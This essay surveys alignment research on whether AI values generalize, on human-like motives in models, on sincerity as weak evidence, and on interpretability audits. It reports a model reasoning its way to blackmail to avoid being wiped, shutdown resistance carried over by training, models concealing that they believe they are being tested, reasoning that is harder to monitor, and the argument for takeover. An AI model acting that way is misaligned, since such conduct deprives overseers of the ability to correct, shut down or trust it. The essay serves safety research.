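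Two findings suggest that the values were partly tied to a role. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in one test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers attribute this to the model falling back on what it had learned from fiction about how AI systems behave. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, and the gap persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

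Lindsey, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, was less encouraging in December. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the obvious method, training on cases like the test, changed behaviour little in other situations. They reported wider effects for a few carefully designed methods, mostly on small and medium-sized models, but said they couldn't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests missed.

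Other studies also suggest that reasons and background matter. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes three small experiments in which models carried a behaviour over to new situations better when they also learned the reason for it. The behaviours included concern for animals and resistance to shutdown, so the method can spread bad traits as well as good ones. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI study that rewarded traits such as truthfulness. One open model improved in new fields and on other alignment tests, but the effects in other models were much weaker.

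In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models given different documents could then go through identical alignment training and end up with different values. A developer who saw only the alignment training examples couldn't have predicted which values either model would adopt. This supports Carlsmith's view that human concepts can guide a system's motives, but also Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that good behaviour in training is compatible with more than one motive.

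### Human motives are not always safe

A system with thoroughly human motives could still be dangerous. People seek power, and prisoners try to escape. According to Byrnes, the desire for approval that makes people keep promises also makes them chase status, claim credit and avoid blame. An AI agent with that desire might well hide a mistake to keep its developer's approval.

AI systems also live under conditions that no person has, since a company can copy a model, rewrite its values or delete it. Carlsmith notes that people generally resist the human equivalents, death and brainwashing, so safety researchers don't want a system that reacts as a person would. In the blackmail test, a model reasoned, much as a human blackmailer might, that Kyle's plan would end its ability to serve its goal and that the stakes justified using the affair.

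After training on ethical advice, the model accepted the decision to wipe it as legitimate and wrote that an AI willing to use blackmail for its own survival deserved to be shut down. Few people would accept their own deletion this way. The training aimed for a character with a healthy human psychology in most respects but an unusual indifference to its own survival. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that a model can combine these traits in these tests, but do not show that the combination would remain stable in a much more capable system.

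The conscientious objector, who refuses to take part in something wrong but doesn't sabotage those who disagree, may be a better human model. An AI system could refuse an order on moral grounds and still allow its developers to retrain it. Even this would not fully answer the classic argument for takeover. As Carlsmith points out, if that argument works at all, it also applies to a system with ideal human values. Such a system would have good reasons to take charge and might find a way to do so without breaking any of its moral rules.

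### When a trustworthy manner is weak evidence

People are used to judging motives from manner. Someone who lies may hesitate or look nervous, and most people find such signs hard to suppress. Developers, however, train AI assistants to give answers that people like, so an assistant can be rewarded for sounding sincere whether or not it has anything like sincerity.

Seeming sincere is weaker evidence of trustworthiness if training makes untrustworthy AI systems seem sincere too. If half of the people in a hypothetical group are trustworthy, and 90% of those and 30% of the others seem sincere, then someone who seems sincere has a 75% chance of being trustworthy. If half of AI systems were also trustworthy, but training made 95% of both kinds seem sincere, a system that seemed sincere would have only a 50% chance of being trustworthy. Users would learn nothing from its apparent sincerity, but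 might feel as confident as they would about a person. Qualifications can also be weaker evidence for AI systems. A lawyer who passes the bar examination has usually learned much that the examination doesn't cover, while an AI system that passes may not have.

A better test of motives uses situations where different motives would lead to different actions. Carlsmith imagines one system that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. For example, schmonesty might forbid false statements but allow true ones chosen to mislead. Additional ordinary conversations wouldn't distinguish the two systems, but a situation where a misleading truth would be useful might. Researchers could assume that a system is honest and predict its behavior in advance. If the predictions were correct under unfamiliar names, in unfamiliar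 tasks and when honesty put the system at a disadvantage, that would be much stronger evidence of honesty than a pleasant manner.

Such tests fail if the system recognises them and behaves differently. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to check for this. The method trains one copy of a model to describe a sample of the original's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A good reconstruction means the description contains information about the activity, although the training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Independent methods supported these findings.

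These checks are becoming more necessary because written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Researchers can also study how motives arise. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. If an assistant became more honest mainly because its graders caught lies, it might behave differently where nobody could catch its lies. Premise 1 of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is a claim about such pressures, so researchers could use these measurements to test it before anyone builds a superintelligence.

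Researchers can test the methods by building a model with a hidden bad motive and asking auditors who don't know about it to find out what is wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI auditors did better on such a task with the descriptions of internal activity than without them, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Pairs of models like Li and colleagues' could provide a harder test. Both models would behave equally well, and auditors would have to work out which had which values before either met a situation that showed the difference.
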